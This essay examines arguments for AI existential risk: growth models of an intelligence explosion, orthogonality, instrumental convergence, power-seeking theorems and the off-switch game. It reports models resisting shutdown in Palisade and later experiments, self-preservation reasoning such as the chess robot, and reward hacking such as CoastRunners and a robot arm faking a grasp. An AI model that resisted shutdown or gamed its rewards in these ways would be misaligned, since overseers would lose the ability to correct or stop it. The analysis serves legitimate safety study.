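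The comparison of intelligence with computing power is weaker, because it depends on the scale used to measure performance. Chess ratings are logarithmic. Every 400 extra points multiply a player's expected odds by ten, so a linear gain in rating is an exponential gain in odds. Thorstad invited his opponents to offer a measure of performance that had grown exponentially, and there is now a good candidate. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that this length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. However, most of METR's tasks involve software, and companies greatly increased their spending on computation over the same period.

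Thorstad is right that defenders of an intelligence explosion carry the burden of proof. But the capability step of the five-step argument requires only that AI exceed people in most cognitive work, which could happen without an explosion. Thorstad acknowledges that some arguments for existential risk don't depend on an explosion. He replies that, because slower growth gives people more time to react, those who make these arguments must do more to show that AI could overpower everyone else and that the matter is urgent.

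### A simple growth model

Better AI adds to the research effort, which can offset diminishing returns. The outcome depends on which effect is stronger. Economists summarise the balance as r, the number of times AI capability doubles for each doubling of research effort when AI does the research.

Suppose the first doubling of capability takes 12 months. Because the researchers are AI, research effort has then doubled too, and by the definition of r it yields 2^r times as much progress per month. But ideas have become harder to find, so the next doubling requires twice as much progress. It therefore takes 2 ÷ 2^r, or 2^(1−r), times as long as the one before. The second doubling takes about 8.5 months if r = 1.5 (a factor of about 0.71) and about 17 months if r = 0.5 (a factor of about 1.41).

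| r | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | First ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 17 | 24 | 34 | about 75 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 | 10 years |
| 1.5 | 12 months | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 | about 3.3 years |

The underlying equation, in the version that Chan and colleagues use, is:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of the AI software, E is research effort, λ measures how much extra effort helps, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If AI does all the research, E is proportional to A, so the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). The growth rate rises over time if λ is greater than β, which means r = λ/β is above 1. The table uses β = 1, which is close to the average of 1.01 in the estimates that Chan and colleagues use. A different β would change the durations but not the threshold of r = 1.

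With r at 1.5, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 41 months, which is not credible. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, treats such a singularity as a sign that the model must stop fitting reality before then. An explosion that ended after ten doublings would still be a thousandfold increase.

The model also has a more basic problem, which is that "capability" in these calculations usually means efficiency, so a doubling lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers of the same quality. Ord calls the result a labour explosion because the AIs don't have to become more intelligent. Tadepalli notes that models of this kind imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If that implication is wrong, r could overstate the effect of adding researchers,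 or leave out the gains from smarter ones.

### What the estimates say

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates r by comparing the growth of research, measured mainly by counting published papers, with improvements in software. *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) and *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) also give estimates, as do Erdil and colleagues (2024), who studied computer chess. Tadepalli collects these figures and adds a new one.

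| Study | Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | Running AI models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several | – | 1–4 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

Tadepalli calculates that the efficiency of AI models has recently doubled 1.07 times as often as the number of research staff at leading companies. Efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year, and research staff about 2.4-fold.

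In Tadepalli's model, an explosion requires both enough efficiency and AI quickly taking over the tasks that only people can now do, which would otherwise eventually hold up progress. The estimates suggest that AI probably would take over those tasks quickly. Both conditions held in 49% of simulations that drew each input from its plausible range. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion. The figure also includes cases where r is only slightly above 1. In the simple model, an r of 1.07 would shorten the first ten doublings from ten years to about eight, which is hardly an explosion.

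Higher estimates imply faster progress. Using averages from Ho and Whitfill, Chan and colleagues calculate that each doubling would take 76% as long as the last. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, progress would be ten times faster after about a year and a half. Davidson and Houlden guess that an intelligence explosion would have about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten years of progress into the same period.

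### What would bend the curve

Computing power is the most serious obstacle. Researchers need it to run experiments, so even a million AI researchers would achieve little without it. Ho and Whitfill estimate that about two-thirds of research spending goes on computing power. In a standard economic model, that share implies that holding computing power fixed cuts the effective r to a third of its value. Their estimate for language models falls from 1.89 to about 0.63, and their other estimates also fall below 1.

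Researchers might get around a shortage of computing power by learning more from small experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) finds in its baseline model that research labour can replace computation fairly easily. But according to Chan and colleagues, the same limited data suggest that an intelligence explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody outside the AI companies knows whether experiments have to grow that much.

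Past progress may also be a poor guide to progress on fixed hardware. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most software progress might come from better data, and that much of the measured gain in efficiency might come from a few changes that work better at larger scales. Those gains would be harder to repeat if computing power stopped growing, so the true r would be lower than the historical one.

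The time needed for each round of improvement also limits growth. Training a leading model can take three months or more, and Ord shows that growth can't approach infinity in a finite time unless the rounds rapidly shrink towards zero length. Companies could shorten them by improving an existing model after its main training, though nobody knows how much this would help. Even with rounds of fixed length, growth could be faster than exponential if each round brought a larger percentage gain than the last.

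### How much AI research AI already does

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of the company's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (Infobae, 2026) takes the later figure in its title from a securities filing, which also put daily code per engineer at more than 45 times the 2024 level. These figures measure the volume of code. Research at Anthropic didn't become 45 times faster, because much of the work is deciding what to build and waiting for experiments.

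Favaro and Wright (2026) provide a better measure in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. They divided the company's research and development into 378 task categories, weighted each by staff time, and rated how far AI had automated it. By this measure, Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from 1% in March, with people supervising only at a high level. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings, and the company published only the totals, so outsiders can't check individual tasks.

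Thorstad's point about bottlenecks applies to the 26%. If that share of the work took no time and the rest went no faster, research would speed up by a factor of only about 1.35. The factor would be 10 at 90% and 100 at 99%. Most of the acceleration would therefore come from automating the last few tasks, which may well be the hardest. Chan and colleagues write that the productivity gains have not yet reached the threshold for an explosion, though they think newer systems are probably getting close.

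## Where would an AI's goals come from?

Even if AI becomes very capable, the five-step argument also requires it to pursue goals that nobody intended. Mueller thinks this step confuses machines with living things. He argues that only living things have preferences, and that a machine's "utility function", which gives every outcome a number for how good it is, is just an equation that people wrote. In his view, anyone who predicts that an AI will try to preserve itself is assuming, without argument, that the machine is like a living thing.

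The warning against assuming that an AI would have human motives is a good one, and one of the best-known papers arguing that AI is dangerous opens with it. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, borrows an example from Yudkowsky about old science-fiction magazine covers on which a bug-eyed alien carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artists wrongly assumed that an alien would share their own tastes. Bostrom thinks an AI could be even less human than the alien, which evolved and so would probably care about food and injury. This isn't very comforting, because a machine without human motives would lack pity as well as ambition and spite.

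### Three senses of "goal"

"Goal" can mean a felt desire, such as a thirsty person's desire for water. It can also mean a training target, which is the score engineers use to adjust a system as they build it, or a pattern of behaviour that adapts to reach an outcome. A chess program presumably feels nothing, but it has a goal in the third sense. If its opponent blocks one attack, it finds another, and a prediction that it will somehow reach checkmate is usually right.

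The five-step argument depends only on adaptive behaviour. If a system gets round every obstacle put in front of it, people have a problem whether or not it feels anything. The mathematician Olle Häggström takes this view in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), where he treats an AI's goal as what it acts to achieve. Mueller may well be right that machines have no desires, and that would matter a great deal to how people ought to treat them, but it wouldn't determine what the machines will do.

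His remark about equations is true of the training target, which people write, but a trained system can pursue something else. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. Although nobody had written an equation that rewarded hoarding keys, the agent came to pursue them as well as opening chests, and in places with plenty of keys it collected them and ignored the chests.

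A better objection than the biological one is that adaptive behaviour comes in degrees. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, imagines a series of thermostats. The simplest turns the heating up and down, and a cleverer one also manages the windows. At the far end is a system that upgrades the house, buys research and builds a mining empire, all to keep one room at 68 degrees. Most of the danger comes from systems near that end, and Grace doubts that customers want them. A system made of very many if-then rules could tidy a house reliably without looking for strange new ways to do it. Employers, too, often prefer people who follow the rules to people who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways.

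In 2022 Grace could imagine an economy where demand was mostly for systems like GPT or DALL-E, which turn an input into an output without pursuing a goal. AI companies have since put a lot of effort into agents that carry out long tasks and work around obstacles, so this version of the argument is now weaker. But an agent can be very persistent within a programming task without pursuing any goal beyond it. A critic who makes this point can accept that machines can have goals and deny only that they would pursue them without limit.

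### Can a very intelligent machine have a terrible goal?

The orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom named, holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. Someone who is good at planning can plan a hospital or a robbery, and a machine could in principle apply the same skill to counting the grains of sand on a beach. He allows some exceptions, since a very simple system may not have room for a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

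The orthogonality thesis means we can't assume that a sufficiently clever machine would be good because it was clever, but it doesn't imply that bad goals are likely. Bostrom makes clear that he is talking about what is logically possible, and one of his ways of predicting an AI's goals is to ask what its designers wanted, assuming they were competent. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people exaggerate the chance of hostile AI by showing that it is possible and then talking as though they had shown it is likely. This criticism is fair because designers' choices can make some goals more likely than others, just as a medical library could hold any book but mostly holds books about medicine because somebody chose them.

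So it matters how close training is likely to get to human values. Yudkowsky has argued that value is fragile, and that a machine whose values left out boredom might fill the future with one perfect moment repeated forever. Grace compares this to drawing a face without a nose. A child drawing from memory might make that mistake, and a person listing human values from memory might make a similar one. But systems that learn faces from many examples almost never leave out the nose. If AI learns values as well as it learns faces, the remaining error may be no larger than the differences between people's values, which people already live with.

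The comparison is imperfect because a face generator's task is to produce faces, whereas a model that learns from human writing may know very well what people value without acting on it, as fraudsters do. Grace accepts that a system might understand its situation and only pretend to have the values its trainers wanted, in which case its real goals could be almost anything.

### The chess robot that resists unplugging

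The argument that an AI would try to preserve itself derives this behaviour from the AI's other goals rather than from an instinct. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) imagines a robot whose only goal is to win as many games of chess as possible against good players. An unplugged robot wins no games. If the robot can foresee this, it has a reason to stop people from unplugging it, and its goal gives it no reason to avoid hurting them. It also has a reason to break into computers for more computing power and to rob banks for money to spend on chess books and tutors, since these would help it play. It would resist a programmer who wanted it to play draughts as well, because it would then play less chess.

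Bostrom generalised this into the instrumental convergence thesis, on which very different final goals favour the same means, such as staying in operation, keeping one's goals unchanged and gaining resources. He dislikes Omohundro's word for these tendencies, "drive", because it suggests an urge. He points out that most people file tax returns without having a drive to do so. They file because not filing would get in the way of almost everything else they want. On this account, an AI would avoid being switched off because that would get in the way of its goals, and it would need no urge to survive.

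This answers the charge that the argument assumes self-preservation, which is its conclusion and not one of its premises. But the premises are still demanding. The robot's goal has to extend into the future. The robot has to represent the fact that people can switch it off, and connect this with losing at chess. And nothing else it pursues can outweigh the advantage of resisting. Omohundro says that these tendencies hold unless something explicitly contradicts them, and he recommends giving machines cooperative goals and constraining them with laws. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) he complains that very intelligent people keep disputing a point his nine-year-old nephew finds easy. The point is correct for the chess robot, but it is much harder to determine whether real systems resemble that robot.

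### Müller and Cannon: two kinds of intelligence

The philosophers Vincent Müller (not to be confused with Milton Mueller) and Michael Cannon think the reasoning goes wrong over the word "intelligence". Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, set out the standard argument like this:

1. People may well build a superintelligent AI, and they would be unable to control it.
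2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk.

They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In the premise about goals, it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good ways to reach a given goal. In the premise about superintelligence, it means a greater degree of the general intelligence people have, which includes the ability to think about whether their goals are any good.

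Using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout leads to a dilemma. A machine with only instrumental intelligence might be superb at the board game Go, but it would know nothing outside the board, so it is hard to see how it could threaten anyone. To become dangerous, it would have to think beyond the game and realize, for example, that it could win by robbing a bank and bribing its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine capable of that thought wouldn't also notice that some things matter more than winning at Go. They find it arbitrary to suppose that it could have the first thought but not the second.

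Häggström replies that no line is needed, because considering a thought is different from accepting it. A superintelligent Go player could consider the claim that killing everyone has negative utility. But if utility for this machine is just the number of games it wins, the claim is false whenever killing everyone doesn't change that number. A very intelligent machine would reject the claim because it is false, just as it would reject the claim that the moon is made of green cheese.

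He gives a similar account of changing goals. Suppose a machine that maximises paperclips considers preserving ecosystems instead. It would compare the two goals by the number of paperclips each would lead to, so it would nearly always keep its original goal. It would switch only in strange cases where switching led to more paperclips, for example if a stronger AI threatened to destroy every paperclip unless the machine took up conservation, and offered to maintain 10^17 paperclips if it agreed.

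This reply rescues the argument's validity, since both premises can now use "intelligence" in the instrumental sense, if that sense is broad enough to include thinking about banks. But it works so well because Häggström's machine has a single, clear goal. People often reconsider their goals because those goals conflict. Häggström attributes this habit to confusion, which he says a superintelligence need not share. That may be true of a machine with a single goal in its code, but one that picked up a jumble of aims in training could be just as confused as people are, and reflection might then change its goals.

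Reflection wouldn't guarantee safety either. Müller and Cannon remark that there are some arguments that human extinction would be the best outcome ethically, and that a superintelligent being might be persuaded by them. If there are objective moral truths that move anyone who grasps them, such a being's behavior would depend heavily on what those truths are. Bostrom also thinks that a machine could be excellent at planning and still lack whatever faculty responds to such truths. Müller and Cannon say their own analysis could be mistaken, and they think highly capable machines with only instrumental intelligence could do very serious, perhaps catastrophic, damage.

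### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) note in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* that LeCun and others had attributed fears of power-seeking AI to anthropomorphism. The paper uses mathematics to examine whether there are grounds for these fears without anthropomorphism, by studying agents that simply follow an optimal strategy for collecting reward in a simplified world.

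In a simple example, an agent can end up permanently in one of four states, one of which is being switched off. The states have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4, but nobody knows which state has which reward. Of the 24 ways to assign the rewards, 6 give the highest reward to being off, and in the other 18 the agent does best by staying on. With 999 states besides being off, staying on would be best in 99.9% of cases. Staying on is usually best because it leaves more end states to choose from, and nothing in the example involves fear of death.

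Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measure it like this:

Power(s) = ((1 − γ) ÷ γ) × the average, over possible reward functions R, of [V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the most reward that the agent can collect from state s onwards when R sets the rewards. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the present state, because the agent can no longer change it. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that is off for good has a power of 1/2, the average value of such a number. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in either has a power of 2/3, because the larger of two such numbers averages 2/3. With ten states to choose from, its power would be about 0.91.

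The theorems generalise this. Roughly, if one choice leaves open every option that another does, apart from relabelling the states, then it is optimal for at least as many ways of assigning the rewards. Turner and colleagues write that the tendency comes "not from anthropomorphism" but from symmetries in the environment. They are right, and this refutes the claim that self-preservation can enter the argument only if someone assumes the AI is alive.

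They acknowledge that their results concern perfect strategies in finite environments, and that even superhuman AI rarely has a perfect strategy. They only conjecture that such agents would gather resources at the expense of others, and they don't yet know when seeking power means taking it from somebody else. They also note that designers don't choose rewards at random. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) reports that later work extended the results to some imperfect strategies and to agents that learn goals of their own. But *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that Alexander Turner, the lead author of the original theorems, has since argued that trained systems don't optimise reward, which is a reason for caution about applying these results to today's models.

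### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad accepts the theorems but denies that they justify much fear. He distinguishes three claims that people often conflate: that power would help with many goals, that many agents would therefore seek power, and that many agents would seek so much of it that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control. The case for catastrophe depends on the third claim, which is far stronger than the other two. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

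He shows that the counting is fragile by replacing the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around in for ever but never leave. In the example above, with nine Dreamland states in place of "off" and the same three states outside, a Dreamland state has the highest reward in 75% of the assignments. By the logic of the theorems, most agents would now choose to enter Dreamland. If that is right, adding such states is an easy solution to the problem. One could reply that a sensible agent would see that the Dreamland states are all much the same, but that reply gives up counting states as a guide to what agents do.

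Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much about an actual agent from facts about other possible agents. For example, he could help an old lady across the street, or rob, blackmail or murder her. Most ways of shuffling the values he puts on those outcomes would make him a criminal, but he doesn't help her by luck, because his upbringing and capacity to learn made him someone who would. Training may do something similar for a machine.

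Dreamland is a serious problem for attempts to derive a probability from the theorems. It is less of a problem for the chess robot argument, which starts from a single goal and considers what would help achieve it, so it doesn't depend on counting goals. The dispute therefore depends on which goals training produces, and there Thorstad relies on what language models already understand. He told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, and asked if it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused, for sensible moral reasons. That is some evidence against the idea that a machine would take every instruction literally. It is weaker evidence about conduct, since a model can give the right answer in conversation and do something else during a task. Experiments on shutdown and scheming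 test conduct more directly.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) replies to an earlier version of this critique, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024), and defends a limited form of convergence. Tarsney assumes an agent that maximises expected utility and whose final goals are completely unknown. Such an agent is more likely to choose one position over another if the first lets it do everything the second does and more. But many positions can't be ranked this way, because different kinds of power are useful to different agents.

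Suppose there are four possible outcomes, and an agent can take one of two positions. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving each of the others with a chance of 1/3. The second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that is happy with every outcome except one should take the first position, where it is certain to be satisfied, because its chance in the second is only 5/6. An agent that wants only one outcome should take the second, where its chance of getting it is 1/2 instead of 1/3. Which position gives an agent more power therefore depends on what the agent wants.

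The difficulty mostly disappears near absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome. Nearly every agent of this kind would want that, unless getting it meant giving up too much or the agent was already doing very well without it. Tarsney thinks convergence may predict rather little in a world like the present one, where nobody can get close to absolute power and trying is dangerous. This ties the second step of the five-step argument to the fourth, because there is less reason to expect AI to try to overpower everyone else if it could never succeed. In the five-step formula, the probability of unintended goals comes before the question of power, but an AI's chances of winning may affect which plans are worth pursuing. Tarsney doesn't argue that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random, and he leaves open how hard it will be to align them.

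### The off-switch game

Even if staying on is useful for most goals, people might be able to give a machine a goal for which being switched off is sometimes useful. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) worked out when this would succeed. Their machine is trying to do what is good for a person but isn't sure what that is. It can take an action without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch the machine off.

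Suppose the machine thinks that the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6, and −10 with probability 0.4.

- Going ahead is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Deferring to a person who always judges correctly is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the person stops the action whenever it would do harm.

The machine gains 4 by leaving the off switch alone, because the person's choice of whether to press it reflects information the machine lacks. This doesn't require the machine to be obedient or indifferent to its own survival.

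The advantage of deferring shrinks if the person makes mistakes. If the person is wrong 40% of the time, a good action goes ahead only 60% of the time, and a bad one gets through 40% of the time. Deferring is then worth 0.6 × 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.4 × 10 = 2, no better than going ahead. The advantage also disappears if the machine is sure the action is good, because it learns nothing by deferring. If the person might then wrongly stop it, deferring is worse than going ahead.

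| Machine's confidence that the action is good | Person's error rate | Go ahead | Defer | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | 2 | 6 | Defer |
| 60% | 20% | 2 | 4 | Defer |
| 60% | 40% | 2 | 2 | Neither |
| 95% | 20% | 9 | 7.5 | Go ahead |
| 100% | 0% | 10 | 10 | Neither |
| 100% | 20% | 10 | 8 | Go ahead |

With these payoffs, a machine that leans towards acting should defer as long as the person is less likely to be wrong than it is. This rule simplifies by assuming that the person's error rate is fixed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a person who errs more often when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any pattern of beliefs and errors, and finds that the machine's choice depends on only five statistics.

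The game gives Mueller's view some support. It shows that intelligent machines need not resist shutdown, and that designers could in principle give them an incentive to accept correction. An earlier attempt, which adjusted a machine's utility function directly, could at best make the machine indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off.

But the incentive exists only because the machine already aims to serve the person. Suppose it has a fixed objective of its own, that the action is certain to score +10 on it, and that the person will stop the machine 40% of the time. Deferring is then worth 6 on average and going ahead is worth 10, so the machine has a reason to disable the switch. To use the game's solution, designers would first have to give the machine the aim of doing what people want, which is much of what they were trying to achieve.

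The machine also has to stay uncertain about what people want, or it loses its incentive to let them switch it off. As it learns more about what they want, it will usually become more confident, while people will probably make more mistakes as its proposals get harder to understand. Both changes push it towards acting without human approval. This is sometimes right, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the child switch it off. Little is lost when the machine's confidence is justified, but if it is confident and wrong, people lose the off switch when they need it. The incentive is therefore reliable only if the machine correctly estimates how much it doesn't know.

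### Would a paperclip maximiser ever stop?

The most famous example of a badly chosen goal is the paperclip maximiser, a machine that turns the whole world into paperclips because nobody told it not to. Mueller objects on economic grounds that each additional paperclip is worth less than the one before and costs more to make as materials run short. A rational producer would therefore stop when the next clip costs more than it is worth, long before using up the whole world.

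The arithmetic is sound if the machine pays its costs. If every clip is worth 1 and the nth clip costs n/1,000, the machine stops at 1,000 clips because the next one would cost more than it is worth. If clips instead lose value as they pile up, so that the nth is worth 100/n, the machine stops at about 316 clips, where 100/n equals n/1,000.

Without a cost, neither machine would stop. In the second case the millionth clip is worth only 0.0001, but that is still more than nothing, so diminishing value ends production only if making clips also costs something. A company has to pay for steel because other people own it and can refuse to hand it over. A machine that could take the steel without paying would face a cost only if its own goal gave weight to what the owners lost. Omohundro lists trade, theft and murder as ways for such a system to get resources.

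Like Mueller, he also expects these machines to reason at the margin. They would move resources between uses until an extra unit was equally useful in each. But this reasoning determines how a machine divides the resources it has, and gives it no reason to stop acquiring more.

Mueller could answer that theft takes effort and that owners fight back. That is true, and it gives an AI some reason not to steal. The strength of that reason depends on how much power people have to defend their property against a machine cleverer than they are, not on marginal utility.

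A goal that can be completed looks safer, though a machine might keep working to make sure it had succeeded. As Grace notes, some utility functions are easy to satisfy, and a machine whose goal was to make exactly 1,000 clips might make them and stop. But if it were only 99% certain that it had made 1,000, a recount could raise its expected success by up to 0.01, and it would keep checking for as long as checking carried no penalty. Tarsney makes a similar point about agents that are easy to please, which still have a use for power because it protects them from the few outcomes they dislike. A designer could prevent the recounts by building a penalty into the goal, say 0.02 for each one. The machine would then stop after making its clips, whether or not anyone could enforce the penalty.

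## Badly set incentives and whether people can correct them

A penalty for recounting paperclips helps only if the designer thinks of recounts beforehand or notices them afterwards. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained an AI to play *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing video game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. They rewarded the AI for points, assuming that a high score would mean it was racing well. The AI found a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing and drove in circles, hitting them again and again. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and never finished the race, but it scored about 20% more than human players on average.

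A year later, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot arm using human judgement instead of a written score. People watched short clips of the arm and chose the ones where it seemed closer to grasping an object. The arm learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding the object.

Both are examples of reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measure used in training without doing the intended task. The boat's designers had chosen a bad score, whereas the people judging the arm knew what they wanted but couldn't see whether they were getting it. That second problem is likely to get worse as AI does work that people find harder to judge. With the arm, though, the researchers solved it by adding lines to the picture to help the evaluators judge depth.

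### Mueller's comparison with laws and contracts

Mueller doesn't think such gaps are peculiar to machines. They also arise in laws, contracts and schooling. A builder who charges by the day has little reason to hurry, and a school that wants good exam results may teach exam technique instead of the subject. Societies survive this because people notice the gap, adjust the incentive and look again. Engineers call this negative feedback, meaning feedback that reduces a deviation, as when a driver keeps a car in its lane. Mueller expects people to treat AI in the same way. His argument has three premises:

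1. People notice when an AI does something other than what they wanted.
2. Once they notice, they can fix it.
3. The gaps don't grow faster than people can close them.

It also needs an unstated premise, that no gap does irreparable harm before anyone closes it.

A simple calculation shows what the third premise requires. Suppose each new generation of AI widens the gap by 20%, and people then close 30% of the widened gap. Each generation leaves the gap at 1.2 × 0.7 = 0.84 times its previous size, so after ten generations it is about 17% of its original size. If people close only 10% each time, the factor is 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08, and the gap more than doubles in ten generations. To stop it growing, they have to close at least a sixth of it each time. The problem can therefore get worse even while people respond to feedback and keep fixing things.

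Mueller's case is stronger than the comparison implies in one respect, because a developer has far more power over a model than a legislature has over a company. The developer can run the model thousands of times in the same situation, read much of its written reasoning, retrain it or delete it.

The comparison also fails because training changes the agent itself, whereas legislators who close a loophole change the rule and leave the company that used it much the same as before. If an AI cheats during training and gets a high score for it, that feedback makes it more likely to cheat again.

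A judge can also consider what a contract was for and rule against someone who followed its wording in bad faith. AI training has no similar check on how a system earns its score unless the developers build one.

Finally, the people who exploit laws are about as clever as the people who write them, yet an exploit can still last for years. From 2009 to 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised an emissions test and cut pollution properly only during the test. Regulators knew exactly what they wanted to measure, but they caught the company after outside researchers drove the cars on real roads. People eventually corrected the problem, as Mueller would expect, but they had time to do so because the harm, though serious, was survivable.

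### The shutdown experiment

If every other correction fails, people can switch the system off. Mueller discusses the best-known experiment on whether a model would let them. In May 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies risks from AI, gave several models simple maths problems. After the third problem, a notice warned that the computer would shut down when the model asked for the next one. The researchers had told the models to allow the shutdown.

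TechRepublic's *These AI Models From OpenAI Defy Shutdown Commands, Sabotage Scripts* reports that OpenAI's codex-mini prevented the shutdown in 12 of 100 runs, o3 in 7 and o4-mini in 1. Models from Anthropic, Google and xAI allowed it every time. When Palisade left out the instruction to allow the shutdown, o3 prevented it in 79 of 100 runs.

Mueller attributes the models' behavior to conflicting instructions. Palisade had told them to solve the problems and also to accept a shutdown that would stop them from doing so. A model that kept going was following one instruction at the expense of the other, which can be explained without supposing that it wanted to survive.

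He is probably right about the main cause, but this is less reassuring than it sounds. Omohundro's imagined chess robot has no desire to live either. It resists being switched off because it could then no longer play chess, and a model that blocks a shutdown to finish a maths quiz is doing the same thing on a very small scale. Evidence that a clear instruction reliably stops the behaviour would be more reassuring.

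Palisade tested this by telling the models to allow the shutdown even if they hadn't finished, and codex-mini still prevented it in 47% of tests. That figure is higher than the original 12% partly because Palisade changed the setup. The biggest change was moving the instruction into the system prompt, where a developer sets general rules for a model. OpenAI trains its models to give developers' rules priority, yet they obeyed the shutdown instruction less often when it was in the system prompt.

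Palisade also looked for signs of a survival drive. When it told the models that they would never run again after the shutdown, all of them resisted shutdown more. Palisade found this hard to interpret, because the models may have recognised that the situation was fictional. In July 2025, it judged that current models posed no significant threat, since they couldn't make and carry out long-term plans.

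A much larger study followed, with more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*). *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) summarises the results for the three most capable. Without an instruction to allow shutdown, o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of trials. When the user's prompt included that instruction, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when it was told that the shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

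Other versions of the test had worse results. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that Grok 4's rate of resisting shutdown rose from 93% to 97% under stricter wording. The instruction's position may explain the difference, since Schlatter and colleagues also found that models obeyed it less often when it was in the system prompt. Palisade's researchers think ambiguous instructions can't be the whole explanation.

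A team at Google DeepMind came closer to Mueller's view. According to Thorstad, it eliminated the resistance in three leading models by telling them exactly how to comply. The resistance also vanished when the team told the models it would wipe them and replace them with something more capable, which should have made a model with a strong survival drive resist more. This is hard to reconcile with Palisade's finding about telling models they would never run again. Small differences in wording seem to matter a great deal.

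A 2% failure rate would be poor for an off switch, but Thorstad gives good reasons not to infer much about catastrophe from these results. Nothing harmful would have happened if the models had carried on, the study used a single task, and most of the persistent resistance came from one model. The argument for existential risk depends on a model resisting shutdown even when carrying on would cause a catastrophe. Many goals would give a model a reason not to resist then, because a catastrophe would also prevent it from achieving them. For example, an AI that cares about its users has a reason to stop if continuing would kill them. But it would have to know about the danger, and, as in the off-switch game, it might be confidently wrong.

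Thorstad also examines a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about an agent that can make someone more likely to press a shutdown button, make them less likely to press it, or leave the button alone. Suppose the agent values staying on at 10 and being off at 4, and there is a 50% chance that someone will press the button if the agent does nothing.

- Leaving the button alone is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7.
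- Cutting the chance of a press to 10% is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4.
- Raising it to 90% is worth 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6.

The theorem concludes that the agent interferes, but it assumes, among other things, that the agent cares only about outcomes and is indifferent to the tampering itself. Thorstad contrasts this with his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting it has found in the street but drops it when he asks. An agent can prefer to carry on and still prefer to stop if someone tells it to. But Thorstad warns that the technical schemes for building such agents greatly reduce performance, which gives companies a reason not to use them.

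### Scheming

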